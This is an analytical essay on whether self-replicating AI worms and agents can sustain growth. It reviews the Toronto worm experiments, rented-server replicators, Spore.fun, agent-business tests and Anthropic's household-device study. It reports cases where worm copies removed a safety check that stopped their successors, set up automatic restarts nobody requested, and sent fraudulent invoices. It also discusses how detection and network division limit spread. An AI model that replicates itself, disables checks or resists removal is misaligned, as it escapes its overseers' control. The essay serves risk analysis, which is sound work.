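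The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines imitated those a company might own, from servers and office computers to a printer and a camera. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on each, but a set-up error made one machine impossible to break into in ten of the runs. The network had no active defence. One unmodified open-weight model, small enough to run on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, did all the reasoning. Each run began with one agent on an extra machine, and nobody intervened after that.

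On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4. Runs reached 5.1 generations on average, with all 15 reaching at least the third and two reaching the seventh. Because the worm could alter its own code, the researchers also inspected the machines directly rather than relying only on its logs.

This is much better evidence that copies can go on copying than a single chain produced after an unknown number of attempts. But copying was easier for the worm than for the agents in the Palisade experiments. The worm's scaffold included ready-made tools for installing and starting a copy, and the worm succeeded in doing so on 88% of the machines it controlled. The Palisade agents also had to install a model, and most of their runs failed after the break-in.

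### Why a finished tree always gives an R below one

With a complete family tree of the copies, the obvious way to estimate R is to count the successors of each system and take the average. As with the worms of the 2000s, the result is below one whatever happened. A tree of N systems contains N − 1 births, so the average is

(N − 1)/N = 1 − 1/N

The average Toronto run produced 20.4 copies, which makes 21.4 systems with the original agent, or 0.95 successors per system. This ratio depends only on the total number of systems, not on how fast the worm spread or whether it was still spreading. A worm that took over a million machines in an hour would average 0.999999 successors per system, and one that made nine copies in a year and then died out would average 0.9.

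The formula R = n × p also gives about 0.95. Across all 15 runs, the worm made 954 attempts on machines and started 306 copies, so p was about 0.32. Each run averaged 63.6 attempts shared among 21.4 systems, so n was about three. But n should be the number of attempts a copy makes in its whole life, and this figure includes only those made before the week ended. A copy that started on the sixth day had only a day to make successors, and by then the easy targets were gone.

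R is the number of new copies a copy makes before it is removed. Nobody removed copies during the runs, so the runs can't measure R. At best, they can show how quickly copies made new ones while there were still plenty of targets.

### Estimates of early growth

One rough approach is to ask which constant R would produce a tree of the observed size. An R of 1.5 over five generations gives

1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.4 + 5.1 + 7.6 ≈ 21

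which is close to the average of 21.4 systems. The same calculation for some of the individual trees gives a fairly wide range:

| Run | Machines in the tree | Generations | Constant R that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| A large run | 27 | 5 | 1.6 |
| A deep run | 24 | 7 | 1.3 |
| A small run | 12 | 3 | 1.9 |

The worm did worse in the small run than in the other runs, but the small run has the highest R because the calculation leaves out time. A tree that reaches a given size in few generations has many successors per copy, even if those successors took all week to appear.

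The figure of 1.5 is probably too low for the first few copies, because it assumes the thirtieth target is as easy to find as the first. If R instead falls in proportion to the share of machines still free, as in the formula for Rt, it has to start at about 1.8 to give the same total. The last generation is also the largest in the constant-R model, but the deepest generation of a real tree may contain only one or two copies. If most copies belonged to earlier generations, the first systems must have made more successors than the model implies.

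The growth curves allow a second estimate. Guan and colleagues describe the growth as "initially linear" and put the time to reach half the network at about five days. If that means half the machines were running a copy, about 3.3 new copies appeared per day at first, and about two per day at the end of the week. Dividing the new copies by the total running time of all systems gives the birth rate, b, for a single system:

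| Period | New copies | Running time of all systems | New copies per system per day (b) | Average life needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 3.3 | 2.7 days | 1.2 | 19 hours |
| First five days | 16.5 | 46 days | 0.36 | 2.8 days |
| Last two days | 3.9 | 39 days | 0.10 | 10 days |

The last column uses R = b/d from the two-rate model. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days. If defenders took that long to remove a copy, R would be about 12 at the first-day rate, 3.6 at the five-day rate and 1.0 at the final rate. The first-day figure is the least reliable because it assumes that the average curve is a straight line from the first hour. The other two still differ by a factor of more than three, nearly all of it due to changes in conditions during the week rather than chance.

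Growth was linear, with the number of new copies per day staying about the same as the population grew from one to more than fifteen. If each copy had made new ones at a steady rate, that number would have risen with the population. There are at least three possible reasons why it didn't. The copies took over the easiest machines first, so later copies faced harder ones. Copies also reserved their targets to avoid attacking the same machine twice at once, which left less for later copies to do. And all the copies in a run shared enough computing power for about ten requests to the model at a time, so when more than ten were reasoning at once, they probably had to wait for one another.

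The first two are almost unavoidable on a small network and would matter less on a large one. The laboratory setup caused the shortage of computing power, but a real worm would also face a shortage unless it took over GPU machines as fast as it made copies. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the three. The runs therefore show that copies kept copying for several generations, but not that the worm could sustain exponential growth.

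### Copies that borrow their model

The worm's design lets copies on GPU machines run their own model, but no copy did so in the 15 main runs. Five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, but the researchers carried out the runs in parallel and had only 30 GPUs for all of them, so they put the model on 30 shared servers outside the network. When a copy needed the model, it sent a request to its parent, which passed it to its own parent, and so on up to the first machine, which queried the servers.

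So none of the 306 copies was self-sufficient. The worm copied its program and instructions for up to seven generations, but the model's weights stayed where the researchers had put them. The first machine was a single point of failure in the main runs, because without it every copy in a run would have lost its route to the model. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, which may be true of the design.

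The researchers assume that the attacker already controls some GPU machines elsewhere, from an earlier stage of the spread. This is plausible for a deliberate release, since an attacker could also rent the machines. But a population of copies that depends on those servers lasts only as long as they do, and finding and shutting down a few servers is much easier than finding every copy.

In a separate test of copying alone, the researchers gave the five machines real GPUs and gave the worm administrator access to them. Out of 32 attempts, 30 (93.8%) produced a running copy, and 22 (68.8%) produced one with its own model. The 95% confidence intervals are about 80% to 98% and 51% to 82%. In the other eight cases, the worm failed to get a model running on the new machine, and the copy used the shared servers instead. Guan and colleagues think that a better-prepared scaffold would close much of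 the gap.

The fallback keeps an outbreak going when an installation fails. It also allows the number of running copies to rise while the number of self-sufficient copies doesn't, so counting running copies could make a worm look harder to stop than it is.

All 32 attempts started from the first machine, and the researchers don't report whether any copy with its own model went on to make another. The Palisade chain, in which each copy ran its own model, is still the better evidence on that point, though only one run has been published.

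By a rough calculation, R is much lower if it counts only self-sufficient copies, meaning those that run their own model. About 15% of the machines were meant to have GPUs. If copies land on machines at random and the rates from the separate test hold, about 11% of copies would run their own model. A copy that makes 1.5 successors would then make only 0.17 self-sufficient ones. Self-sufficient copies would each have to make about nine copies to sustain a population by themselves.

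Copies without their own model still help the population grow if they can reach a machine that has one, because they may find further GPU machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example of this effect for a different kind of attack on AI agents. Neither of the two classes of agent in the example could sustain the spread on its own, but together they have an R of 1.092 because each also infects the other.

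The same could happen with a worm like the Toronto one. Here are some made-up numbers:

| Parent | Successors with their own model | Successors without one |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own model | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Has no model of its own | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each kind of copy makes fewer than one successor of its own kind, but R, the largest eigenvalue of the table, is about 1.23. A researcher who tested each kind separately and counted only successors of the same kind would wrongly conclude that the worm must die out. If defenders stopped the copies that lack a model from reaching one, the second row would drop to zero and R would fall to 0.5, even if they removed no copies.

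### Retries in place of reliability

Only about a third of the worm's attempts produced a copy. It took control of the machine in 346 of 954 attempts, or 36%. The paper gives a higher success rate for breaking in, 44%, because it counts only the 785 attempts in which the worm had correctly identified the machine's weakness.

The worm still reached most of the network because failure cost it little. When one copy gave up on a machine, the same copy or another could try again later. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

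1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.32, the chance of at least one success is 69% in three tries and 85% in five. On one machine, for example, only 11 of the worm's 34 attempts succeeded, but because it averaged more than two attempts per run, it got in during 11 of the 15 runs.

Retries help much less when the same obstacle stops every copy. The break-in success rate ranged from 100% on the easiest machine to about 2% on the hardest, where the worm got in once in 54 attempts. The six hardest machines took up nearly a third of all attempts but accounted for only about 6% of the successful break-ins. The overall success rate combines quick early successes with long runs of later failures, so it probably underestimates the chance of success in the first few generations.

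Some copies also repaired failed successors. On a few machines, a safety check meant to keep the worm from running outside the laboratory malfunctioned and stopped new copies from starting. In several cases the parent found the check, removed it and tried again successfully. The worm could not reach the barriers around the network, and they held. These repairs suggest that a line of copies can survive errors that would stop a program with fixed behaviour. They also mean that a copy's code may differ from its parent's, so test results for the original may not apply to its descendants.

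Because the worm's copies shared information, one copy's success could help the others. In a run that Guan and colleagues left out of their results, they had accidentally included the test network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords and shared them among its copies, and it then spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop all the copies but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave of growth. Conditions in this run were unusually easy, but any outbreak with R above one can grow back from a single copy missed in a clean-up.

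In two other cases, the worm arranged for a copy to restart automatically if someone stopped it. Neither its instructions nor its scaffold called for this, and the researchers undid the change when they found it. Such behaviour would lower the removal rate, which raises R as much as a higher success rate does.

### Sparse targets and active defenders

Retries were cheap in these runs because nobody was watching. The worm failed about 43 times per run to make about 20 copies, so a defender would have had roughly two failed attempts to notice for every new copy. Suppose that each attempt, successful or not, leads to the removal of the attacking copy with probability h. A copy then makes 1/h attempts on average, and

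R = p/h = 0.32/h

R is above one only if fewer than about one attempt in three gives the attacker away. Defenders can therefore miss most attempts and still keep R from rising above one, and they can miss even more if most machines are secure. If only one machine in ten had a weakness the worm could exploit, and the worm made a full attempt on each machine, p would be 0.032 and R would be above one only if fewer than about one attempt in thirty led to removal. A worm that learned to recognise secure machines early would need fewer full attempts, so R could stay above one against more vigilant defenders.

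Guan and colleagues call the density of vulnerable machines artificial and write that the runs test neither the search for rare targets nor survival under active monitoring. Every machine could also reach every other, which they regard as the worst case for a defender. On their website, they add that even basic division of the network into separate parts would substantially limit the worm's reach. Dividing a network reduces the number of targets each copy can find, so it can push R below one even if no copy is detected.

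Other features of the study favoured the defender. The researchers gave the worm no means of hiding, and it left regular traces that monitoring software could look for. It also ran on a fairly small model from 2025. The worm took five days to reach half of a small network, which is slow compared with the worms of the 2000s, but the researchers expect the time to fall as models and hardware improve.

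The supply of targets can also grow for a worm that can use new information. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model was trained. Given the published information during the runs, the worm broke into those machines in 41 of 67 attempts, a higher rate than its average. Each newly announced flaw could add targets until owners install the patch, which often took months in the earlier outbreaks.

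Some of the public claims went further than the runs. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* says the worm can seize control of an entire network, but the average run put copies on 62% of the machines, and no run took all 33. Guan and colleagues argue that their caveats don't affect the core finding that reasoning, self-replication and stolen computing power combine into a self-sustaining process. But they tested these parts in separate experiments. The worm spread using the researchers' computing power, and the test in which it set up its own model didn't require it to spread.

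David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, called it a "wake-up call" (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*). He also pointed out that defenders can use the same kind of AI to find and fix weaknesses before a worm does. If they did so widely, a worm like this one would have fewer targets and a lower R, even if its model kept improving.

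## Servers that rent and pay for their own copies

The Toronto worm took over its machines without permission. A copy can also rent a machine, which requires money but no break-in. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a system that works this way. Each node is a rented server that shares freely licensed videos and has its own Bitcoin wallet. When a node has enough money, it rents another server, installs its own software there and gives the new node something to start with.

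The nodes follow a few fixed rules and contain no AI model, so they can't look for new ways to earn money or get round an obstacle that their designers didn't foresee. Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the fleet on one workstation rather than on the open market. They used a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of SporeStack, a real marketplace that rents out servers for Bitcoin. Each "server" was a container on the workstation, and a simulated day lasted about 22 seconds. The node software was almost the same as the version meant for real servers.

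### The life of a node

A person sets up the first node by hand, and the rest is automatic. Every twelve hours, each node checks how many days of rent it can pay for, at about €98 per 30 days or €3.27 a day. It then goes through these rules in order:

1. If its lease has less than two days left, it sends all its Bitcoin to the richest node it knows of and lets the lease run out.
2. If the lease has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
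3. If it could pay for a child and still have about 90 days of rent in reserve, it starts one.
4. Otherwise, it waits.

The child gets the same software and list of videos as its parent, a 30-day lease, a new wallet, and 40% of the Bitcoin the parent has left after paying for the lease. It also inherits a number called caution, with a small random change. After starting a child, a node must keep a reserve of 60 × (1 + caution) days. The first node has a caution of 0.5, so its reserve is 90 days.

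Unlike the Fudan chain, which lost the instruction to replicate, this system loses nothing between generations. However, its nodes share some weaknesses. They all rent from one marketplace, and outside the simulation they would check the same code repository every minute and run any update they found. Whoever controlled that repository could stop the whole fleet at once.

### A lump sum of 10,000 euros

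In one run, the first node started with €10,000 and no node had any income. The fleet grew to 33 nodes in the first 25 days and then stopped growing. Nodes began to expire on day 49, and the last one expired on day 153.

The nodes shared a fixed sum. €10,000 pays for about 3,060 days of rent, enough to run one server for over eight years or 33 servers for about three months each. The median node lasted 90 days.

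Dogariu and Pouwelse's formula shows how the money thins out. A node with enough for D days of rent keeps 0.6D − 6 days when it starts a child, and the child gets the other 0.4D + 6, including its lease. To keep 90 days in reserve, a parent needs at least 160. Here is what this means for a line of eldest children, if all of them have the default caution:

| Generation | Days of rent at the start | Children it can afford |
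|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,058 | 6 |
| 1 | 1,229 | 4 |
| 2 | 498 | 3 |
| 3 | 205 | 1 |
| 4 | 88 | 0 |

Applied to the whole family, the same rules give 28 nodes, a little below the 33 in the simulation, where caution varied.

The node in generation 4 has the same software as the first node and works just as well. Only the induction argument's premise about resources fails, but that is enough to end every line. A researcher who followed the eldest children for three copying steps would have seen every step succeed and found no sign in the copies themselves that the line was about to end.

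### How much a node has to earn

To keep growing, a fleet needs income. Suppose that a parent pays for its child's set-up and first month of rent, that the child pays the rest of its own rent, and that it spends whatever is left on children. The number of children it can afford is then

R = (lifetime income − rent it pays itself) / cost of one child

R is above one if a node's lifetime income, less its rent, is more than the cost of one child.

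As an example, let rent be €100 a month and set-up €20, so that a child costs its parent €120. A node that lasts six months pays for five of them itself, or €500:

| Income per month | Lifetime income | Left after rent | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €600 | €100 | 0.83 |
| €110 | €660 | €160 | 1.33 |
| €150 | €900 | €400 | 3.33 |

A node that earns exactly its rent can keep running but can't replace itself, because it has no money left for the €20 set-up. In this example, R reaches one at a slightly higher income, about €103 a month.

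R also depends on how long nodes last. A node that earns €110 a month makes a profit of €10 a month, so it takes two months to earn back its set-up cost. If providers or defenders shut nodes down sooner than that on average, R is below one even though every node earns more than it costs to run. At €150 a month, a node earns back its set-up cost in only about twelve days, so defenders would have to shut nodes down much sooner to keep R below one.

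*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets two separate conditions for AI agents. An agent's expected revenue must cover its operating costs, and new copies must appear faster than others can take them down. But revenue also has to pay for the new copies, so an agent that only just covers its operating costs can't meet the second condition for long. The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* goes directly from agents that earn more than they spend to agents that survive, replicate and evolve. That inference is roughly right if set-up is cheap and agents last a long time, but wrong if they are shut down before they have paid for a successor.

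Income per node will also fall as the fleet grows if the number of customers is limited. Suppose the nodes in the example share €1,100 a month. Ten nodes earn €110 each, and R is 1.33. With eleven, each earns €100 and R is 0.83, so the fleet stops growing at about ten. The number of customers limits this fleet just as the number of vulnerable machines limited the worms.

### 510 days with simulated income

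In the other main run, Dogariu and Pouwelse themselves paid the nodes. They set the payments at up to ten times the rent, partly because their private Bitcoin network lost about half the payments. The total rose with the number of nodes, so a shortage of customers could never limit the fleet's growth.

With that much money, the fleet grew from one node to about 70 in 60 days, doubling about every ten days. It then held between 40 and 80 nodes until day 510, when the workstation crashed. In all, the fleet had 268 births and 190 deaths.

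The fleet's size stayed stable because the researchers controlled its income. The workstation could run only about 60 containers reliably, so they stopped all income when the fleet reached 60 nodes and restarted it when the number fell to 40. R was well above one while the fleet had income and fell below one when the income stopped.

Even in these conditions, about 160 of 270 nodes lasted less than 80 days. A few that received large payments early on ran for hundreds of days and could afford many copies. The researchers divided the payments at random, so these nodes did better by luck. As in the COVID-19 example, a few nodes made enough copies to keep the population going.

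The run shows that the copying machinery works for well over a year when money is plentiful. EternalSeedBox can't yet charge its users, so the run didn't test whether anyone would pay. Dogariu and Pouwelse calculate that its storage costs about €241 per terabyte per month, roughly ten times the commercial rate. They hope to attract users whose content other services would remove.

### Selection among lines of copies

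If copies differ and pass those differences on to their own copies, the lineages that leave more successors make up a growing share of the population. Suppose half of a population has an R of 1.5, the other half has an R of 1.1, and every copy passes on its R unchanged. After ten generations, about 96% of the copies belong to the lineages with the higher R. An R measured on the first few copies would then underestimate the R of later ones.

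In EternalSeedBox, caution was the only trait that could evolve. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected less cautious nodes to multiply faster while they had income and more cautious ones to survive better when it stopped. After day 200, the less cautious half of the nodes started child nodes about 50% more often during income periods (0.0294 a day against 0.0198), but the more cautious half died more often during pauses in income (0.0088 a day against 0.0066). The researchers conclude that selection favoured low caution, and suggest that the pauses were too short for savings to matter.

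But the less cautious lines didn't take over. On day 450, low-caution nodes made up about 40% of the fleet and high-caution nodes about 43%. The middle group had shrunk from 43% on day 90 to 16%. If less cautious nodes had a lasting advantage of this size, and income came in about half the time, they should have gone from equal numbers on day 200 to outnumbering the more cautious nodes by about three to one on day 450.

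Chance is a plausible explanation, because the fleet was small and there was only one run. A node that got rich early had many descendants with similar levels of caution, so a few lucky families could have raised one group's birth rate or another's share, whatever effect caution had. It would take many more runs to find out. Even a clear result would apply only to caution, a single number that the researchers kept between 0.35 and 0.9. A node could become more or less thrifty, but it couldn't evolve a new way to earn money or avoid being shut down.

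### AI agents that had to pay their way

The closest real case with AI models is Spore.fun, which Hu and Rong followed for several months in *Spore in the Wild* (2025). Its agents, built on language models, paid for their own computing power by issuing cryptocurrency tokens and promoting them on social media. An agent whose tokens reached a total value of $500,000 could make copies of itself with slightly altered settings. Under the rules, agents that missed the target had to delete themselves.

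The original agent, launched in December 2024, produced two successors. The next three generations contained six, four and one agents. The average number of successors per agent, generation by generation, was therefore 2, 3, 0.67, 0.25 and zero. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

The early growth came during a craze among traders for the tokens. Other traders, some of them automated, soon began buying up each new agent's tokens the moment they appeared, which drove away ordinary buyers. The agents' income came from speculation on their own tokens rather than payment for work, and that kind of income can disappear for every copy at once.

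Unlike an EternalSeedBox node, an AI agent could look for different work when one source of income fails, or move to another provider. Agents also seem to be fairly good at spending money. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes a test in which agents got $10, $50 or $200 to buy computing power and data for machine-learning tasks, and the stronger agents reliably did better with larger budgets.

But an AI agent costs more to run than an EternalSeedBox node. Qu and colleagues give about a dollar an hour as a very low operating cost for a current model. That is about $720 a month, some seven times the node's rent.

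So far, agents have mostly failed to cover their costs in real markets. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for every one of 15 businesses run by Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the totals. Longer attempts include a café in Stockholm with an AI manager and human staff (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*) and one person's agent that had to earn the cost of its server (Manifund, *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*).

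| Test | Length | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven agents with $300 each | 72 hours | $0 | about $3,160, mostly on running the models |
| Fifteen businesses with $1,000 each | 77 hours | $826 | about $3,570, without the cost of running the models |
| One café | about four weeks | $5,700 | over $16,000 |
| One agent with its own server | one month | about $1 | about $300 |

Three days is very short for a new business, and the café's spending included set-up costs, so these losses don't prove that the agents could never make a profit. But they make it unlikely that a copy with 30 days of prepaid rent would reliably earn enough to replace itself. Among the 15 businesses, those run by GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least because it spent little, but it also sold nothing, so it had no income to pay for another copy.

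Agents do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with about $15,500 on average. A few agents have also obtained real money. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and Hu and Rong mention one that obtained $50,000 from the investor Marc Andreessen. Like the €10,000 in the simulation, a gift of that kind could pay for a burst of copies but not for their upkeep.

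Agents are closer to breaking even on individual jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects, worth about $600 on average. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5 did acceptable work on 16.1% of the projects it attempted, compared with 2.5% for the best agent of October 2025. If clients paid the average price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, Fable 5 would earn about $97 per attempt. The testers let it spend up to $150 per project, so it would make a profit only if it spent less than about $97 on average.

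A self-sufficient copy would also have to find clients, and keep them while failing on five projects out of six. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even these newer models fell short of the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. Fable 5's weights are private, so the copy would have to earn money with a weaker model.

However, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If an agent's earnings stayed the same while its running costs halved, it could go from a steady loss to an R above one without becoming more capable. Competition might prevent this, because cheaper agents would also push down the price of their work.

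Most of these tests also measured only lawful income, but crime plays a large role in METR's account of how rogue agents might fund themselves. Some agents in the Bottleneck Labs test did move toward crime. Two of them sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work that nobody had ordered. Nobody paid, and the researchers cancelled the invoices.

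## Anthropic's tests of small models on household devices

A copy has to earn money if it rents its machine, and it has to find a GPU machine before it can take one over. Household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens are much more common than GPU machines, and many have weak security, so copies that could run on them would have far more targets. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic published a study of whether small models could spread this way, and concluded that such models may be months away from being capable enough to do so.

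According to a Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), the study divides replication into four stages: finding a device, gaining control of it, getting a model running on it, and continuing from there. The third stage is harder on household devices than in a data centre because household devices differ so much in processor, memory and software. One wrong choice during installation can leave the model unable to run.

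### Three separate experiments

The main results come from three experiments, and in none of them did a model install a copy of itself. Another Chinese report, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), identifies the model that did the installing and the model it installed:

| Hardware | Who did the installing | Model installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 real TV boxes | The researchers | Gemma4-26B-A4B | Ran at 0.39 tokens a second |
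| Nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ran on eight of the nine |
| Eight cloud machines imitating Android devices | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Reached all eight in four of five trials, seven in the other |

The TV boxes were unbranded Android models that cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory. No single box could hold the Gemma model, whose 26 billion parameters would need 13 GB even at half a byte each. The researchers gave each box two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and each box passed its results to the next. Together, the boxes produced one token (a word or part of a word) about every 2.6 seconds. At that rate, a 400-token reply would take about 17 minutes.

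This experiment shows that a fairly capable model can run on very cheap hardware, and that one "copy" may be a group of 15 devices, all of which have to keep working. It doesn't test replication, since people set everything up.

For scale, Zhou and Freeman considered Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. At 15 devices per copy, it could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. 量子位 gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips could produce. At the measured speed, they would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. Either figure is tiny by data-centre standards, so the concern is less the copies' computing power than the number of separate places where they would be running.

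The second experiment used nine types of hardware, ranging from the Jetson Nano, a small circuit board, to a Mac and a computer with a powerful graphics card. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of them. This seems to count the types on which it succeeded at least once, not how often it succeeded, because in a related test the same model succeeded in only 45% of its first-generation attempts.

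The result still matters for the induction argument, which depends on each copy finding an environment like its parent's. A model that can set up software on eight quite different machines doesn't need the next machine to match the last one. The installed model was about the same size as Qwen, so a machine that can run it can probably run Qwen too.

### Who did what in the network test

The network test came closest to a complete replication, but the model that made the decisions, a large open-weight model called GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, never ran on the devices. The emulated devices were too small for it, so it ran on a separate server, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. Its job was to set up Llama 3.1 8B on each device.

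The devices therefore ended up with a working model, but not the model that had put it there. In von Neumann's terms, the offspring came without a constructor. The spread depended on the server, much as the Toronto worm depended on its shared model servers, and would have stopped if the server had gone down. Zhou and Freeman warn, correctly, that the kind of replicator they fear on household devices would have no central point to shut off, but the system they tested could have been stopped at the server.

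It isn't clear whether the AI or the researchers' testing software started each new copy. 量子位 reports that the AI did, after the newly installed model passed a check. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, that the testing software launched the AI programs. Both accounts could be right if GLM-5.2 issued the command and the testing software carried it out, or if Kurtzer meant only the first program.

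In the Palisade runs where an agent had to start the next agent itself, it succeeded in only 3 of 48. If the testing software started the next agent in the network test, four successes out of five would overstate, possibly by a lot, what GLM-5.2 could do alone.

Reaching all eight devices also doesn't prove that copies made further copies. The worm began on one device, and if every device could contact every other, the first agent could have set up the other seven itself in a single generation. A chain seven generations long would give the same result. 量子位's account suggests that newly started agents did look for further devices, but it doesn't show which agent set up which device.

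Zhou and Freeman also built a larger network that would better distinguish between these possibilities. Its 17 devices formed two groups of eight, joined by a single device that could contact both. The worm started in one group and could reach the other only by taking over the linking device and searching again from there. 爱范儿 describes this layout but doesn't give the result.

There were also only five trials, so the 95% confidence interval for the chance of reaching all eight devices runs from about 28% to nearly 100%. Across the trials, GLM-5.2 reached 34 of the 35 devices that started without the worm, which suggests that it rarely got permanently stuck. But all the devices ran the same emulated version of Android, so whatever worked on the first would probably work on the rest. The network test was therefore a much weaker test of adaptation than the one with nine types of hardware.

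### Capable models are too large, and small models fail

A replicator on household devices needs a model small enough to run there and capable enough to complete the whole process. 爱范儿 puts the upper limit at roughly 30 billion parameters, even when several devices share the model. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model tested that completed the process, is too large, and the smaller models couldn't carry out the steps in sequence.

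Models that fit on a single cheap device are smaller still. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, compressed to 768 MB, on a home computer with 4 GB of memory. Saxton gave the model a list of three devices it was allowed to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and didn't exist. This was one informal trial, but the task was far easier than installing a model on an unfamiliar machine.

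However, small models have replicated on other hardware. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion-parameter limit, copied itself in a chain across four machines in the Palisade study, and a 14-billion-parameter model copied itself in three of ten trials at Fudan. In both studies, the target had a suitable GPU. So the capability a system needs depends on where it has to replicate, and a model that can spread among machines with GPUs may still fail on TV boxes.

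To test whether help from a larger model could close the gap, Zhou and Freeman let Qwen3.5-9B consult Claude Opus 4.8 when it got stuck. According to 量子位, this made no difference, because the small model couldn't work out what to ask. Even if it had worked, the copies would have depended on a model that Anthropic could cut off.

### Notes left for later copies

A record of earlier attempts did help. In another test, each new instance of Qwen3.5-9B inherited the previous instance's code, software environment and short notes on what that instance had tried and what had failed. Over six generations, the success rate for setting up a model was 45% in the first and between 61% and 84% in the later ones. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

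This is evidence that a line of copies need not get worse. A copy can inherit its parent's exact weights and also information the parent didn't start with. 量子位 compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

With the same number of attempts per copy, raising the success rate from 45% to 84% would increase R by 87%. If each copy got only one attempt, a line of copies would have about a 2% chance of getting through five set-ups in a row at the lower rate and about a 42% chance at the higher one.

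But as 量子位 describes the test, the researchers' software started each new generation when the previous instance failed or got stuck, and it handed over the files. To produce the next generation, an instance didn't have to find a new device, gain control of it or send its notes there. The test therefore shows that inherited notes can be useful, but not that a replicating system would write good notes and pass them on reliably.

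The later instances also inherited code and a software environment, so some may have started with a half-finished installation. Part of the improvement could come from more time on the same job. To isolate the effect of the notes, the researchers would have to compare new instances with and without them, each starting from scratch on a different device.

Whether 84% is a real improvement on 45% also depends on how successes were counted. If 84% is the share of attempts that succeeded within one later generation, the improvement is real. If it is the share of set-ups completed by that generation, retries alone could explain it, since three independent tries with a 45% chance each would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

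Six generations may also be too few for the drawbacks to appear. Raizada and colleagues' worry about clutter applies to notes that get longer with each generation. A small model is less able to tell useful advice from outdated advice, and a wrong note could mislead every descendant that reads it.

### Where the doubling time of days comes from

Zhou and Freeman expect this kind of replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. They base the estimate on how much work one installation takes and how fast a model can run on TV boxes. Qwen3.5-9B would need about 28 to 51 hours per installation, according to 爱范儿. For the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0xAI机器学习's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) gives 71 to 150 hours without optimising the configuration.

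At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma's run times imply that it has to produce about 100,000 tokens if it takes 71 hours and about 210,000 if it takes 150. If Qwen needed about as many, it would have to run at roughly one token a second to finish in 28 to 51 hours, which is plausible for a smaller model on the same hardware.

To get from a set-up time to a doubling time, suppose that every copy starts a new set-up as soon as it has finished the last one. If each set-up takes T hours and succeeds with probability p, the number of copies is multiplied by 1 + p every T hours, so

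doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

When every set-up succeeds, p is 1 and the doubling time equals T, which is 28 to 150 hours, or about one to six days. This matches the published estimate. At the first-generation success rate of 45%, the doubling time is almost twice as long.

As 爱范儿 describes it, the estimate combines only speed and workload, so it seems to assume that nobody cleans or unplugs an infected device and that there is always another device to infect. It also seems to leave out the time needed to find and gain control of the next device. The time needed to send the weights would probably matter less, since 13 GB would take about an hour and a half at 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection.

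Adding removal gives a threshold. Let L be the average life of a copy, and suppose the removal rate is constant. A copy then survives one set-up period with probability e^(−T/L), so the population grows only if (1 + p) × e^(−T/L) is above one. This means that L has to be longer than T/ln(1 + p):

| Model and set-up time | Doubling time if every set-up succeeds | Average life needed for growth | Doubling time at 45% success | Average life needed for growth |
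|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 28 hours | 1.2 days | 1.7 days | 2.2 days | 3.1 days |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 51 hours | 2.1 days | 3.1 days | 4.0 days | 5.7 days |
| Gemma 26B, 71 hours | 3.0 days | 4.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.0 days |
| Gemma 26B, 150 hours | 6.3 days | 9.0 days | 11.7 days | 16.8 days |

The doubling times in the table ignore removal. The 45% rate is for Qwen, and a larger model might do better.

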